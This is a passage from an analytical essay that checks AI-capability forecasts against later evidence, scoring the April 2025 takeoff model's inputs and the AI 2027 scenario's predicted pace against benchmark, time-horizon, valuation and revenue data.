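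These results are compatible with METR's, because AI can speed up research a great deal by writing code, running experiments and fixing errors while people supply the ideas. The results are stronger evidence against a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, which would also have to supply ideas and report its results honestly. However, the test covers only one technique, with a tiny budget by an AI company's standards, and Owen and Bye expect scores to rise quickly. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found a similar weakness outside research. None of the six AIs tested met Epoch AI's standard for an employee on real tasks from Epoch's own work.

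A one-time advance, such as a new training method, can also speed up benchmark growth for a while without starting a feedback loop. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures by April, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. METR's attribution of the latest acceleration to AI is meant to rule out this kind of explanation, but it is a guess, and outsiders can't examine its basis.

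### Scoring the April 2025 inputs

By late 2026 there was enough evidence to check some of the April 2025 forecast's inputs against their stated ranges.

| Input | April 2025 range | Evidence since | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench saturation, Lifland | September 2025 to January 2031 | Best score 1.13 at the end of 2025; saturation is 1.5 | Undecided, but not too late so far |
| RE-Bench saturation, Jurkovic | August 2025 to November 2026 | Same | Inside only if AI reached 1.5 by November 2026 |
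| Doubling time | 2.5 to 9 months | 4.3 months for AIs since 2023; recently 3.6 | Inside |
| Time horizon in November 2026 | 7 to 146 hours (implied) | About a work week | Inside |
| Gain in algorithmic progress from AI in early 2025 | 3 to 30 percent | Developers 19 percent slower in METR's trial | Probably too high |

We can't yet tell from RE-Bench scores whether Lifland's interval or Jurkovic's is more accurate. The best score rose from about 0.6 in the April write-up to 1.13 by the end of 2025. A straight line through those two points reaches 1.5 in mid-2026, which is inside both intervals, though the two scores may not cover exactly the same tasks. No published score seems to settle the matter. AI companies have had little reason to produce one, since Anthropic was already calling its own AI research tests nearly saturated in late 2025, according to *wunan's Shortform*.

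The doubling time was the most accurate input. METR's January figure of 131 days (about 4.3 months) is close to the April median of 4.5 months. The latest figure of 3.6 months is at about the 30th percentile of the interval, although it includes any speedup from AI since 2025, which the April models treated separately.

The April interval for the doubling time also implies a range for the horizon. GPT-5 had a 50 percent horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025. Fifteen months of steady doubling from there would give 23 hours at 4.5 months per doubling, with a range from 7 hours at 9 months to 146 hours at 2.5 months. METR's November figure of about a work week is within that range and above the 23-hour figure. This isn't a second success for the April forecast, because the horizon and the doubling time come from the same measurements. The November figure is also close to the 80th percentile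 of Cotra's January forecast, whose median was 24 hours. Kinniment and colleagues warn that AI's research abilities are getting harder to measure.

The forecast's assumption about the speedup in early 2025 is the one most likely to have been wrong. Lifland and Jurkovic wrote the forecast before METR published its trial. The trial tested open-source developers, so it doesn't directly measure algorithmic progress at an AI company, but it led Lifland and Jurkovic to lower their estimate. The AI Futures Project later put the speedup in late 2025 at about the level it had originally assumed for the start of that year.

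So AI help started below the level assumed in the April forecast and, if METR is right, then grew faster than projected in the 2026 forecasts. The inputs that fell inside their intervals extended trends with several years of data. The estimates for the gaps after RE-Bench had much less evidence behind them, and nothing has tested them yet.

### Grading the AI 2027 scenario

The authors also graded the scenario's predictions. For each number in the scenario, they estimated how fast events were moving compared with the predicted pace, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when the scenario was published in April 2025, and the scenario had a leading company reach $500 billion in June. OpenAI reached that valuation by October, taking six months instead of two, so its pace was about a third of the predicted one.

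In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (February 2026) estimated that overall progress was running at roughly 65 percent of the pace AI 2027 had predicted. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. OpenAI's annualised revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion against a predicted $18 billion. Progress on SWE-bench Verified was far behind. The best score rose from 72 to 74.5 percent by mid-2025, against a predicted 85 percent. The overall figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. Weighting each category equally gave 58 to 66 percent, while the individual predictions had a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent.

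The time horizon was growing 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the April 2025 model adjusted to the scenario's speed, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the erroneous curve on the AI 2027 website. The forecast's best-known graph therefore showed much too fast a pace, although the model behind the forecast was about right.

By August the grade had risen to between 70 and 90 percent. The authors had dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the slow result on SWE-bench, which may explain some of the increase. Their largest error was in public attention to AI, which had hardly risen in the survey they used. A commenter argued that this shouldn't count towards a pace for AI capabilities, and Kokotajlo agreed that leaving it out might be better. The scenario also wrongly predicted that China would consolidate its AI projects under the state in mid-2026.

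Kokotajlo used the grade as a further forecasting method. The scenario allows 1.75 years from publication to the Automated Coder, so at 75 percent of its pace the wait is

$$\frac{1.75}{0.75} = 2.33 \text{ years},$$

which ends in mid-2027. At 60 percent it ends in early 2028. He moved his August median one month earlier because of this.

The method assumes that events will keep lagging the scenario by a constant proportion. The speedup of AI research was one of the slowest items in the August grading, partly because the authors had lowered their estimate of its starting point. Three months later, they calculated that a speedup of 1.7 put that item five months ahead of the scenario.
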